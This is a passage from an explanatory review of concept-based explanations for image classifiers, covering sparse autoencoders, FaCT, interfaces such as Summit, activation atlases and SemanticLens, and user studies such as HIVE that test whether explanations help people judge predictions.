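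ConEx scales this map to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a relevance map for the class, so a location is bright only if the concept is present there and contributed to the answer. It then blacks out the concept's region, measures how far the class probability falls, and uses the drop to weight the map. The final heatmap is the sum of the weighted maps, which the user can separate into named concepts.

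Multiplying the contribution map by the presence map changes the proportions between positions. In the invented layer, ears contribute 2 points to Labrador at P1 and 1 point at P2. If an activation of 2 counts as full strength, the presence map is 1 at P1 and 0.5 at P2, so the product is 2 and 0.5. The product makes P1 look four times as important as P2 instead of twice, and it adds up to 2.5 instead of the 3 points that ears contributed.

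For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.1 on a test that uncovers pixels in order of importance, compared with 58.0 for the next best method and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. On the matching test that removes pixels, where lower is better, the scores were 8.5, 9.5 and 12.7. ConEx's lead over the next best method is small, and it has an advantage on these tests because it weights its maps by the effect of removing regions. It also led on artificial birds with known parts and in a study where people matched highlighted concepts to examples.

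Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-like concepts may reduce the influence of misleading background patterns on explanations. This would be a disadvantage for someone looking for errors, because if the classifier relies on people in the background, the explanation should show it. A language model describing a malamute would be unlikely to list the tops of human heads, and even if it did, a filter that favours coverage of the object would work against that concept. The heatmaps also work only for convolutional networks so far.

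### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither a list of names nor a chosen class. It is a small network trained to reproduce the activations $x$ at one position after passing them through a much longer list of features $z$, most of which must be zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = D^\top z$$

Each row of the dictionary $D$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest feature values and has no penalty. For most of the vision transformers that Colin and colleagues studied, the dictionary had 7,680 features, ten times the length of the activation list, and 38 were active at each position.

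Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) on one photograph describes many channels with fewer groups. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has more features than there are channels, but only a few are active at a time. It learns these features from over a million photographs, so each feature is the same in every photograph and for every class. A user can therefore look up what else activates a feature or compare how it affects two classes. The extra features also offer a way to split a channel that responds to several unrelated things.

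The sparsity penalty doesn't always favour the features a user would want. Suppose an SAE has to represent the ear and fur activations (2, 1), with all feature directions of length 1. Separate features for ear and fur have values of 2 and 1, so the penalty is 3. A single feature for their combination has a value of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. If ears and fur usually occur together, the penalty favours the combined feature, even if the classifier treats them differently.

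### Whether people understand the features

In the clicking test described earlier, Colin and colleagues compared two supervised transformers, trained on labelled images, with four general-purpose networks, known as foundation models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. The test used the three features most important to the model for each of 559 photographs. The last column shows how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

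| Model | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S, supervised and smaller | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. Colin and colleagues conclude that this is not a trade-off for greater ability, because the scores did not correlate significantly with performance on other tasks, but that is weak evidence with only six models. For example, the correlations between the three measures of understanding and image segmentation performance ranged from −0.54 to −0.77, which would be a substantial trade-off if it held for more models.

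The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's heatmaps were, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. It makes sense that people find a feature easier to locate when it covers one small area. But the same kind of heatmap determined both the concentration and the correct place to click, which may explain part of the correlation. Concentration also had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement between descriptions, a measure that avoids this problem.

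### Concepts with holes

Many features are diffuse or patchy. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show maps in which a feature for grass or a staircase has holes in the middle of the object, while other features represent the missing patches. They attribute this to training, which treats each patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches would not change the value of the training objective.

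An alternative, Spatial-SAE, predicts part of each patch's features from its neighbours and uses a separate set of features for the rest, such as edges and small objects. Training penalises differences between neighbouring patches in the predicted part. If a feature has the values 1, 0, 1, 1 along a row of patches, the squared differences add up to 2. If the values are 1, 1, 1, 1, the sum is 0.

On DINOv2, Mencattini and colleagues compared the features with hand-drawn outlines of objects and regions. With TopK, the match rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of what a classifier trained on the labels achieved. The new features reproduced the activations less accurately, especially in fine detail.

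They consider this loss acceptable, arguing that concepts persist across neighbouring patches and that accurate reconstruction can favour features with mixed meanings. A sceptic could reply that if the network's activity is patchy, an explanation should show that. Comparing features with outlines drawn by people shows whether they match human categories, but not whether the classifier used the lost detail. Ratings of the feature maps also improved, but a language model gave those ratings, so it remains unclear how much easier people would find the new features to understand.

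### Different features from the same network

Training also starts from random numbers, so two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn different dictionaries. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained each type three times and matched the most similar features across runs. Only about 4,000 of the 12,288 features in a standard SAE for CLIP had close counterparts in the other runs. Some matched TopK features with low similarity responded to unrelated images. A user who builds an explanation on such a feature might not find it again after retraining.

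To find the cause, Choi and colleagues created artificial activations from a known dictionary. TopK recovered a dictionary of 3,072 features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but for 12,288 features the similarity was only 0.18. Part of the problem was the encoder, which estimates all the feature values in a single step. When they kept a well-recovered dictionary and searched for the best feature values for each input instead of using the encoder, the values were much more accurate.

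Their method, ConSDL, runs this search throughout training and discourages features that are active together from becoming too similar. It recovered the artificial dictionaries almost perfectly. For CLIP, the number of features with close counterparts rose to about 9,000, but training was slower.

In the artificial data, consistent dictionaries were usually also correct, with a correlation of 0.90. That is a good reason to prefer them if real activations have a similar structure. However, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a method could make the same mistake every time, so consistent features may still be wrong. They also note that some concepts may not correspond to single directions at all.

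ConSDL also divides concepts more finely than a standard SAE. The SAE had one feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five, for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. This differs from the fragmentation that Mencattini and colleagues describe, because the features represent different details and not just different patches of the same thing. But a reader who wants only a few concepts may need to group these features again.

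### Measures that disagree

Researchers often judge SAEs by automatic measures, such as how well an SAE reproduces the activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares several such measures on 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and image collection. It adds a measure in which a language model reads captions of image patches, guesses what a feature detects, and predicts how strongly the feature responds to patches of other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

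Nearly all the SAEs reproduced at least 90% of the variation in the activations, but their average scores on the new measure ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The new measure also didn't correlate strongly with any other measure, including one designed to detect whether a feature has a single meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single automatic measure can establish that features are interpretable.

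Their evidence that the new measure matches human judgement is weak. It comes from 16 people, two features and 14 images, with a correlation of 0.62 and a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. A low score can also mean that the captions were too vague. About half of all features were active at once in one type of SAE and a fifth in another, compared with about 0.5% in the SAEs that Colin and colleagues tested. Features that are active so often are unlikely to have clear meanings. The type with under 1% of features active scored between 0.28 and 0.43, so the general conclusion may be too pessimistic about sparse features. The warning against relying on one measure still holds and also applies to the language-model ratings of Spatial-SAE.

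### Making the decision pass through the concepts

A feature can be clear and stable without affecting the classifier's answer. An SAE attached to a finished network also leaves some activity unexplained, and that activity can affect the class score. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by inserting the SAE into the network, so that later layers receive only the activations rebuilt from its features.

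The network also uses special layers, called B-cos layers. Such a layer computes a weighted sum and multiplies it by a factor that grows with how closely the input's direction matches the weights. No constants are added, so for any given photograph, the class score is exactly a weighted sum of the feature values:

$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_{x,y} \tilde{w}_k(x,y)\, z_k(x,y)$$

The inner sum is the contribution of concept $k$. The program can divide each concept's activation among the pixels in the same way. For a photograph of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the class score. Inserting the SAE lowered the B-cos networks' accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points.

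Because all classes share the same concepts, a user can compare two classes' scores directly. An ordinary map did not show why the network mistook a basketball photograph for volleyball. The concepts showed that a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt, and limbs had contributed to both scores, while one other concept had supported only volleyball and another only basketball. A user could not get this kind of explanation from the merged dog group in the invented layer.

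Even when contributions add up exactly, they don't predict the effect of removing a concept, because the weights $\tilde{w}$ depend on the input. Suppose a simple B-cos unit has the weights (1, 0) and receives two features with values 3 and 4. The weighted sum is 3 and the matching factor is 3/5, so the output is 1.8, all of it contributed by the first feature. Removing the second feature, whose contribution was zero, raises the factor to 1 and the output to 3.

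Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also tested the contributions by deleting concepts, starting with those that contributed most. The class score and the network's overall accuracy fell faster with this ranking than with rankings by Sobol index or gradient, especially in earlier layers. In one layer, accuracy collapsed after they had removed only a few concepts, which contributed to every decision. Even when they protected these concepts from deletion, ranking by contribution still did best.

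This is good evidence that the contributions identify concepts the network depends on, though it doesn't show that the exact percentages are meaningful. Concepts that support every decision may also rank highly in an explanation without helping to distinguish basketball from volleyball. FaCT explains only networks built this way, so someone with an ordinary classifier would have to replace it to use FaCT.

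## Interfaces for whole classes and whole models

When a concept keeps its meaning from one photograph to the next, users can ask what a classifier has learned about a whole class, as well as why it gave one photograph its label. Displays for a whole class combine thousands or even millions of images. Their designers have to decide what to count or average, and users can't see the details this leaves out.

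### The choices behind a display

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes a scheme that describes an interface as a set of elements. Each element has content, such as activations or attributions, and a style of presentation, such as a heatmap or an optimised picture. It also has a layer, a way of dividing that layer into parts, and operations such as filtering. The table applies the scheme to an ordinary saliency map and to the 2018 article's opening display, which lets users compare two classes for one photograph.

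| Choice | Saliency map | Comparison of two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Attribution to one class | Attribution to two classes, and activations |
| Presentation | Heatmap | An optimised picture for each channel, and a heatmap |
| Layer | Input image | Inception 4d |
| Division | Pixels | Channels |
| Operations | None | Filter channels by attribution; hover over one to see where it is active |

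These displays differ in every row, but a designer can also change one row at a time. For example, dividing Inception 4d by position instead of channel produces a spatial map again. Designers can also use the scheme to find new displays. Olah and colleagues propose displays that also attribute answers to training photographs. A user could then see which photographs contributed most to the answer "Labrador retriever", or to the response of the floppy-ear detector.

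The scheme has no row for how a display combines images, since each of the article's own displays explains a single photograph. For whole classes, how to combine images may be the most important choice. Olah and colleagues also suggest judging displays by whether using them leads people to false conclusions about the model. A display that combines many images can mislead people in this way even if every number in it is correct.

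### A graph for each class

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) built SUMMIT, a web display that covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes in GoogLeNet. It opens with a map that shows each class as a dot, close to other classes that activate similar channels. Users can switch between nine layers and watch the dots move. A sidebar lists the classes by similarity to the selected one and shows the network's accuracy on each.

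Selecting a class opens its attribution graph. Each row of the graph is a layer and each picture is a channel. A larger picture means that the channel was among the most active in more of the class's photographs, and a thicker line means a stronger connection. Hovering over a channel brings up the ten image patches that activate it most. The program builds the graph as follows:

1. For every photograph of the class, it finds each channel's highest activation at any position.
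2. It scales these values so that each layer's values add up to 1, then records the most active channels until they make up 3% of the total. If all 528 channels of Inception 4d were equally active, this would be about 16 channels. It is fewer when some channels dominate.
3. It counts the photographs in which it recorded each channel.
4. For each pair of channels in neighbouring layers, it calculates what the lower channel adds to the higher one at every position, and keeps the largest value. It records the five lower channels that add most to each higher channel, and again counts photographs.

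The result has a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections, far too many to display. Hohman and colleagues reduce it with personalised PageRank, a version of the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. If $p$ holds the scaled activation counts and $M$ the scaled connection counts, the ranking $r$ satisfies

$$r = d\,M r + (1-d)\,p$$

where $d$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the connections matter. A channel ranks highly if it is often among the most active or is well connected to other high-ranking channels. The graph keeps the top channels in each layer, up to 7.5% of the layer's total.

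The graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, has many detectors for fingers, hands and people in its early layers, but none for fish before Inception 4d. Most of the training photographs show a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which people don't normally hold because of its venomous spines, contains no detectors for people.

Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people to recognise tench. This is plausible, but the graph is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because the calculation never uses the class score. Detectors for people would be active in these photographs whether or not they made "tench" more likely. Removing the people from some tench photographs would be a better test. Hohman and colleagues suggest starting from relevance scores instead of activations, which would partly address this problem.

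They also found five channels that appeared in the graphs of many classes but seemed to detect nothing meaningful, including one that responds to the frame of the image. They excluded these channels and recalculated all the graphs, which made the graphs easier to read. But they didn't check whether the network relied on the channels, so the new graphs may omit something that affects the network's answers.

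Counting also hides which features occur together. If half the photographs of a class showed hands and the other half showed water, the graph would contain both, and a user might think the network responds to the combination. Because the program keeps only the largest contributions, a channel that mainly suppresses another is unlikely to appear. Hohman and colleagues evaluated Summit by exploring examples themselves, without a user study.

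### A map of averaged activations

Channels rarely act alone, so looking at them one by one can be misleading. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compare channels to letters, and the combinations that often occur to words. They made maps of these combinations in four steps:

1. They ran a million ImageNet training photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations of all channels at one random position in each.
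2. A dimensionality reduction program called UMAP placed these million lists of activations on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell, and optimised a picture to match each average.
4. They labelled each cell with the class that its activations support most on average, estimated by activation times gradient.

On the map for Inception 4c, the images shift from animal heads to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and water. Users can also choose a class and fade out the cells that don't support it. For "fireboat", the areas that remain at Inception 4d look like windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the water and cranes presumably help the network distinguish the two classes.

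Averaging can produce combinations that no photograph contained. Suppose a cell holds two lists from the invented layer, (2, 1, 0) from a Labrador and (2, 0, 0) from a beagle. Their average is (2, 0.5, 0), which would look like an ear with a little golden fur. The Labrador's list contributes 5 points to "Labrador" and 4 to "beagle", and the beagle's list contributes 2 and 4. The average is 3.5 for "Labrador" and 4 for "beagle", so the cell is labelled "beagle", although one of its two lists contributes more to "Labrador".

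Users can also mistake a label for a description of the picture. Some cells that show only water support "starfish" or "sea lion", because those animals live in water. In early layers the labels are fairly arbitrary, since a simple texture hardly favours any class.

The layout is also an unreliable guide to the network. Carter and colleagues warn that it can change considerably with UMAP's settings, and that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features. Similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers, so users can't compare the maps position by position. Carter and colleagues drew some paths across a map that look meaningful, such as one from single fruits to piles of fruit, but they chose them after seeing the map and don't know what the paths correspond to in the original activations.

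Carter and colleagues tested some of what they learned from the maps. A display comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" contained a picture that resembled both a shark's teeth and the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

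They then tried sets of ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the intended class in about 2 out of 5 photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each patch. They also compared the patches with random noise to check that the patches did more than cover up evidence.

This is stronger evidence than Summit's examples, because the researchers used the display to predict an error and then caused it. An arbitrary object would be unlikely to make the network predict one particular class out of 1,000 so often. But Carter and colleagues chose the comparisons by hand and note that many class pairs don't yield such patches. They tested only one network, and they didn't study whether other people could make similar discoveries.

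### Linking classes, concepts and photographs

Both of these displays require some knowledge of hidden layers. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) designed *ConceptExplainer* for people without that knowledge. It shows users only groups of image segments that serve as concepts, not channels.

To find the concepts, the program runs ACE on 50 photographs of each class, using activations in Inception 4c, and keeps only the groups that pass TCAV's significance test. This left 1,211 concepts across 143 ImageNet classes. The program then groups similar concepts from different classes, such as the stripes of zebras and lionfish.

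Users can start from a class, a concept or a photograph. One panel has a map of classes and a table showing which ones the network confuses, and another has a map of all the concepts. In the middle, each selected class has a card listing its concepts by influence, with lines to similar concepts on other cards. Below the cards, a grid shows how each concept influenced the classification of each photograph, and users can click on a photograph to see its segments.

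In one of the paper's examples, the table of confusions leads to 11 photographs labelled "tiger cat" that the network classified as "tiger". The photographs do seem to show tigers, so the labels were wrong. A user who saw only the concepts might have blamed the network for confusing a cat's stripes with a tiger's.

The lines between classes can be misleading, because the program treats two concepts as similar only if they fall into the same group. With fewer groups, more concepts would look shared, even though the network had not changed. Users can change the number of groups, but they have to know that it affects the lines.

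Huang and colleagues tested the display on ten people without expertise in deep learning, nine of them graduate students in computer science. Sessions averaged 86 minutes. Participants examined single classes, compared similar ones and looked for concepts shared by seven kinds of vehicle. They generally found the display easy to use, and some noticed the mislabelled tigers without prompting.

They also got stuck on concepts with no recognisable theme, and four found it hard to match concepts with segments of a photograph. One participant asked why the network had misclassified photographs in which the concepts had a strong positive influence. Users can't tell from the display, because a concept can raise the score for a class and still leave it below another class's score. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether participants' conclusions about the network were correct.

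### Searching a network with words

A user who suspects that a network relies on watermarks can type "watermark" into SemanticLens instead of browsing through many pictures or concepts. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer and colleagues describe how it uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to index another network's hidden units.

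For each unit, the program collects about 30 image patches that activate it strongly. It crops them with the relevance method of Achtibat and colleagues, so that they contain little besides what the unit responds to. CLIP turns every patch into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists, $\vartheta_k$, represents unit $k$. CLIP also turns the search text into a list $t$, and an empty text into $t_0$. The program ranks the units by

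$$\cos(t, \vartheta_k) - \cos(t_0, \vartheta_k)$$

where the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Subtracting the match with an empty text reduces the influence of features that most image patches share.

In a ResNet50, a search for "person" found units that seem to respond to hijabs and to dark skin. Automatic labeling with the same index found more than 100 units related to dogs, but none for two breeds of cattle, Angus and Hereford. Dreyer and colleagues call this a gap in the network's knowledge, but the network could represent a breed through a combination of units, which a search of single units would miss.

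The average is also a poor summary of a unit with several meanings. If CLIP's lists for cats and cars were at right angles, a unit that responded equally to both would have a cosine of only 0.71 with each. A search for "cat" could rank it below a unit that responds to something merely similar to cats. SemanticLens tries to detect such units by splitting their patches into two groups and comparing the averages. But it can't correct CLIP's mistakes, and it uses only the patches that activate each unit most strongly.

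### Auditing the class "ox"

Dreyer and colleagues also use the index to check whether a classifier gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. For each class, the auditor writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts, which tend to appear in photographs of the class but don't define it. For "ox", the valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious ones included palm trees, carts and "Indian person". The program compares each unit with both lists and estimates how much the unit contributes to the class.

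The ResNet50 did have units for horns and fur that contributed to "ox", but it also had units for all three spurious concepts. To see how much the spurious units mattered, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that contained the spurious concepts but no ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. They measured the difference with the AUC, which is the probability that a random ox photograph scores higher than a random generated picture. It is 1 if the network separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if it can't separate them at all.

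| Generated pictures | AUC |
|---|---|
| One spurious concept (person, palm tree or cart) | above 0.98 |
| All three together | 0.91 |

A palm tree alone therefore does little to make the network predict "ox". With all three concepts present, the generated picture outscored the ox photograph in about 9% of pairs, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the generated pictures. The audit had found a real weakness, but a user could easily have overestimated it from the list of units alone.

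Dreyer and colleagues then audited 26 other classes. In every one, some of the units that contributed to the class matched no valid concept, including units for snow in "shovel" and for children in "screwdriver". These mismatches don't establish that all 26 classes have a serious problem, because a unit can fail to match when the auditor's list is incomplete or the unit has several meanings, and the generated-picture test covered only "ox".

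### When removing the labelled units is not enough

A VGG-16 network had learned to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin conditions. SemanticLens found units in it for signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil, but also units for rulers, plasters and reddish skin. The network used the units for plasters and red skin as evidence against melanoma.

Dreyer and colleagues tried to correct this in two ways. They removed 40 units they had labelled as spurious from the 512 in the second-to-last layer. Separately, they retrained the network after removing photographs with these artefacts and pasting artefacts at random onto others. Both methods improved accuracy on clean photographs, and accuracy on melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

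But even without the 40 units, the network's accuracy on photographs of other conditions fell by more than 20% when Dreyer and colleagues added a reddish tint to them. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. The remaining units presumably still carried information about skin colour, even though their labels didn't mention it, so a search for suspicious labels can miss units that respond to the artefact.

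The SemanticLens paper's user study, with more than 218 participants, compared people's judgements of image patches with automatic scores for how clear a unit's patches are, how similar two units are, and whether a unit has several meanings. The correlations were above 0.74. This supports using the scores to screen units, but the study didn't test whether SemanticLens helps people find faults in a classifier.

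### From a word to a group of features

A single unit is often too small or too mixed to represent a concept. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, presents a way to find a group of sparse-autoencoder features for a word. It is a search method without an interactive display, and Baker tested it on the image generator SDXL-Turbo, not on a classifier. For "horse", it works roughly like this:

1. The program generates pictures of horses and other objects, and a segmentation program outlines the object in each.
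2. It ranks the features by how much larger their share of the total activation is inside the horses than inside the other objects.
3. It trains a simple linear classifier to tell patches inside the horses from patches outside them, using only the top-ranked features.
4. It looks for the smallest number of features, up to 64, with which this classifier is at least 95% as accurate as one that uses all of them.

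The last step uses a binary search, which halves the range of possible numbers each round. It needs about six rounds instead of up to 64, as long as adding features never makes the classifier worse.

A feature that is good for detecting horses may not be one the generator uses to draw them, so Baker suppressed the chosen features and checked whether the object disappeared from the pictures. The table compares ESSI with SAeUron on 20 kinds of object. SAeUron is an earlier method that generates many test pictures during its search. "Automatic" and "searched" refer to how each method chose the suppression strength.

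| Method and strength | Object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| ESSI, automatic | 67.6% | 99.0% |
| SAeUron, automatic | 72.2% | 97.8% |
| ESSI, searched | 82.7% | 99.5% |
| SAeUron, searched | 93.7% | 98.3% |

The automatic setting is meant to choose a strength at which a second classifier recognises the object in at most 5% of the patches where it did before. Yet the object was still recognisable in about a third of the finished pictures. Baker points out that this check covers only one part of the generator, and that later parts or the text prompt can bring the object back.

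ESSI needs roughly 28 trillion calculations per concept to select its features, about 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron's 250 quadrillion. But ESSI's better results also require a search for the best strength, which takes another 30.6 quadrillion calculations and reduces the advantage to about eight times. Baker also found that two other methods gave very similar results with almost the same number of calculations as ESSI.

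The search needs only outlined images and recorded activations, so it could probably work for a classifier too. The equivalent test would be to suppress the features for "watermark" and measure how much the class score falls.

### Which tools are still available

SemanticLens is the easiest of these systems to obtain. Its package page, *A package for mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI model with SemanticLens*, offered version 0.2.1 in May 2026, with functions for text search and detecting units with several meanings. Fraunhofer HHI, one of the institutes that developed SemanticLens, links to a browser demo on its *SemanticLens* page. The demo covers searching, describing and evaluating units, but the page doesn't list audits among its functions. Users who want to audit their own classifier will probably have to install the software.

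The older systems are closer to published demonstrations than to maintained products. The activation atlas article was still online in August 2026 and comes with notebooks for making new comparisons. Hohman and colleagues released Summit's code, data and a web version, and Huang and colleagues released the code for ConceptExplainer. The released code may not run with current software or work on newer networks.

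Neuronpedia, a website for browsing hidden units and features, is more actively maintained. In November 2026 it added 8.6 million units from nine models. But its releases are mainly for language models, so it is of limited use for investigating an image classifier.

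## What users learn from each kind of explanation

People can find a display such as ConceptExplainer easy to use without learning anything true about the network, so it matters what a user study measures. Researchers have asked people whether they like an explanation, whether they recognise what it depicts, whether it helps them spot a wrong prediction, and whether it lets them predict what the classifier will do with a new image.

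Suppose a classifier labels a picture "wolf" whenever there is snow in it, and a heatmap correctly highlights the snow. Users will recognise the snow at once, and after a few examples they can predict the classifier's labels almost perfectly, though they may dislike the map because it doesn't highlight the animal. But they can't tell from the map which labels are wrong, because it looks the same for a wolf in the snow as for a husky in the snow, so they have to be able to tell the two animals apart themselves.

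*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies of saliency maps, separates tasks about the image, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, from tasks about the AI, such as predicting which class it will choose. It notes that the two can give different results, and includes both because questions about the AI matter to developers and to people who evaluate a system's safety.

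### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, 950 people in all. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks whose designers meant them to be easier to explain:

- BagNet collects evidence for each class from small regions of the image and adds it up, so its heatmap shows the parts of that sum.
- ProtoPNet compares regions of the photograph with prototypes, which are patches from training photographs. It has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species and chooses the species with the highest weighted similarity.
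- ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one of them is present.

Most of the tests used images of birds, which few participants could identify, and nearly all hid the class names, so people had to rely on the explanations. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The last column of the table is the first figure minus the second. It would be 100 if people could separate right from wrong predictions perfectly and 0 if they couldn't separate them at all.

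| Method and images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, people accepted about 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. It is less clear that the explanations caused this trust, because no group rated predictions without them. The researchers did not include such a group because the class names were hidden, so participants would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Even so, the group would have shown how often people accept a prediction by default.

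In the distinction task, participants saw four possible predictions for a photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. They could no longer accept every prediction, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also said which class they thought the classifier had chosen. These are the results for birds.

| Question | Classifier was | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
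|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Which class is correct? | wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Which class did it choose? | right | 69.2% | 50.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Which class did it choose? | wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | not reported | not reported |

When the classifier was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM maps identified the class it had predicted more than half the time, but did no better than chance at identifying the correct class. They probably looked for the most convincing map, which tended to be the one for the predicted class, so their strategy worked for finding the correct class only when the classifier was right.

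BagNet always chooses the class with the strongest heatmap, so participants only had to find the reddest of four maps to know its choice. They succeeded about half of the time when BagNet was right and less than a third of the time when it was wrong. The maps for its top classes apparently look too similar. Maps for the two most likely classes in ordinary networks have the same problem.

Participants valued the explanations even though they had barely helped them find errors. After the task they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 on average, where 3 means fair and 4 means good, and lowered this to 3.5 once they saw their scores. They said they would give up the explanations only for a model with 6.2% higher accuracy in low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% higher in high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

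### What the test asked of prototypes

HIVE's results for the two prototype methods depend heavily on how HIVE presented the methods to participants. ProtoTree's tree has 511 decision points, and participants made only the last two decisions. For ProtoPNet, participants saw matching pairs of patches without most of the technical details.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE splits the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one matches, although the network uses those strengths to decide. They consider detailed ratings unreliable when people disagree about what each point on the scale means. They also criticise the rectangles that mark the patches, because a rectangle can include part of the bird when the network matched only the background.

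In one test, participants saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, each with the relative strength of its match and a number representing its class. They then guessed which class the network had predicted. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 48.8% of the time for ProtoPool, a related network in which classes share prototypes.

The 96% doesn't contradict HIVE's 54.5%, because the tasks were different. HIVE's participants had to find the correct species, while participants in Davoodi and colleagues' study could ignore the birds and pick the number that appeared most often near the top of the list. That study also used only photographs for which the top ten prototypes alone gave the network's original answer, which excluded the decisions that were hardest to follow. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds met this condition.

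Another of their tests suggests people could follow the count without understanding the matches. Participants thought a ProtoPNet prototype and the region it matched showed similar things only 40.4% of the time.

### Reading a heatmap's colours

People may do badly with heatmaps because heatmaps are hard to read. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose a model called CUE, in which a person perceives an explanation, then comprehends it, then interprets it. To test the model, they showed each of 455 people 16 photographs with heatmaps in three colour schemes, and asked whether the classifier's prediction was correct.

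People were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 73%. More than half had rated their experience with such explanations as intermediate or advanced. The study's statistics probably treat "correct" as the positive answer, in which case people accepted about 70% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. Those figures are very close to HIVE's for Grad-CAM on birds.

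The colour scheme made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did affect how people with impaired vision felt about the task. The 78 participants who reported an impairment, mostly colour blindness, were less confident than the others and found the task harder and less efficient. Labarta and colleagues measured the gap with an effect size that is 0 when two groups answer alike and 1 when everyone in one group gives a better rating than everyone in the other. For efficiency, the gap was 0.25 with an ordinary blue, white and red scale, 0.69 with a softer version of it, and 0.52 with Cividis, a scale designed for people with colour-vision deficiency.

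Labarta and colleagues consider this evidence for their model, because a change in legibility affected effort and confidence. But interpretation, the last step, did not change. Because everyone was close to guessing, the study would have been unlikely to detect a colour scheme that made people interpret the maps worse. The result suggests that designers should test an accessible colour scheme on the people it is meant for. Poor legibility is also unlikely to explain the low accuracy, since people without impairments did no better.

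### Learning to predict the classifier

In the studies so far, participants, including those who used the structured attention graph, could see the explanation while they answered. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, removed the explanation before the test. They argue that participants who can still see it could get the answer from it without learning anything about the classifier.

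Each participant went through three sessions. In each one they studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, depending on their group, explanations. Then they predicted its answers for seven new photographs without any explanations. If $K$ is the number of photographs studied, the usefulness of an explanation is

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ explained examples})}{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ unexplained examples})}$$

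The overall score combines the three sessions. A score of 1 means the explanations didn't help, and a score below 1 means people did worse with them. The study recruited 1,150 people, and each took part in only one condition. One group saw heatmaps that had nothing to do with the classifier, to test whether any heatmap would make people pay more attention. That group scored between 0.94 and 1.02.

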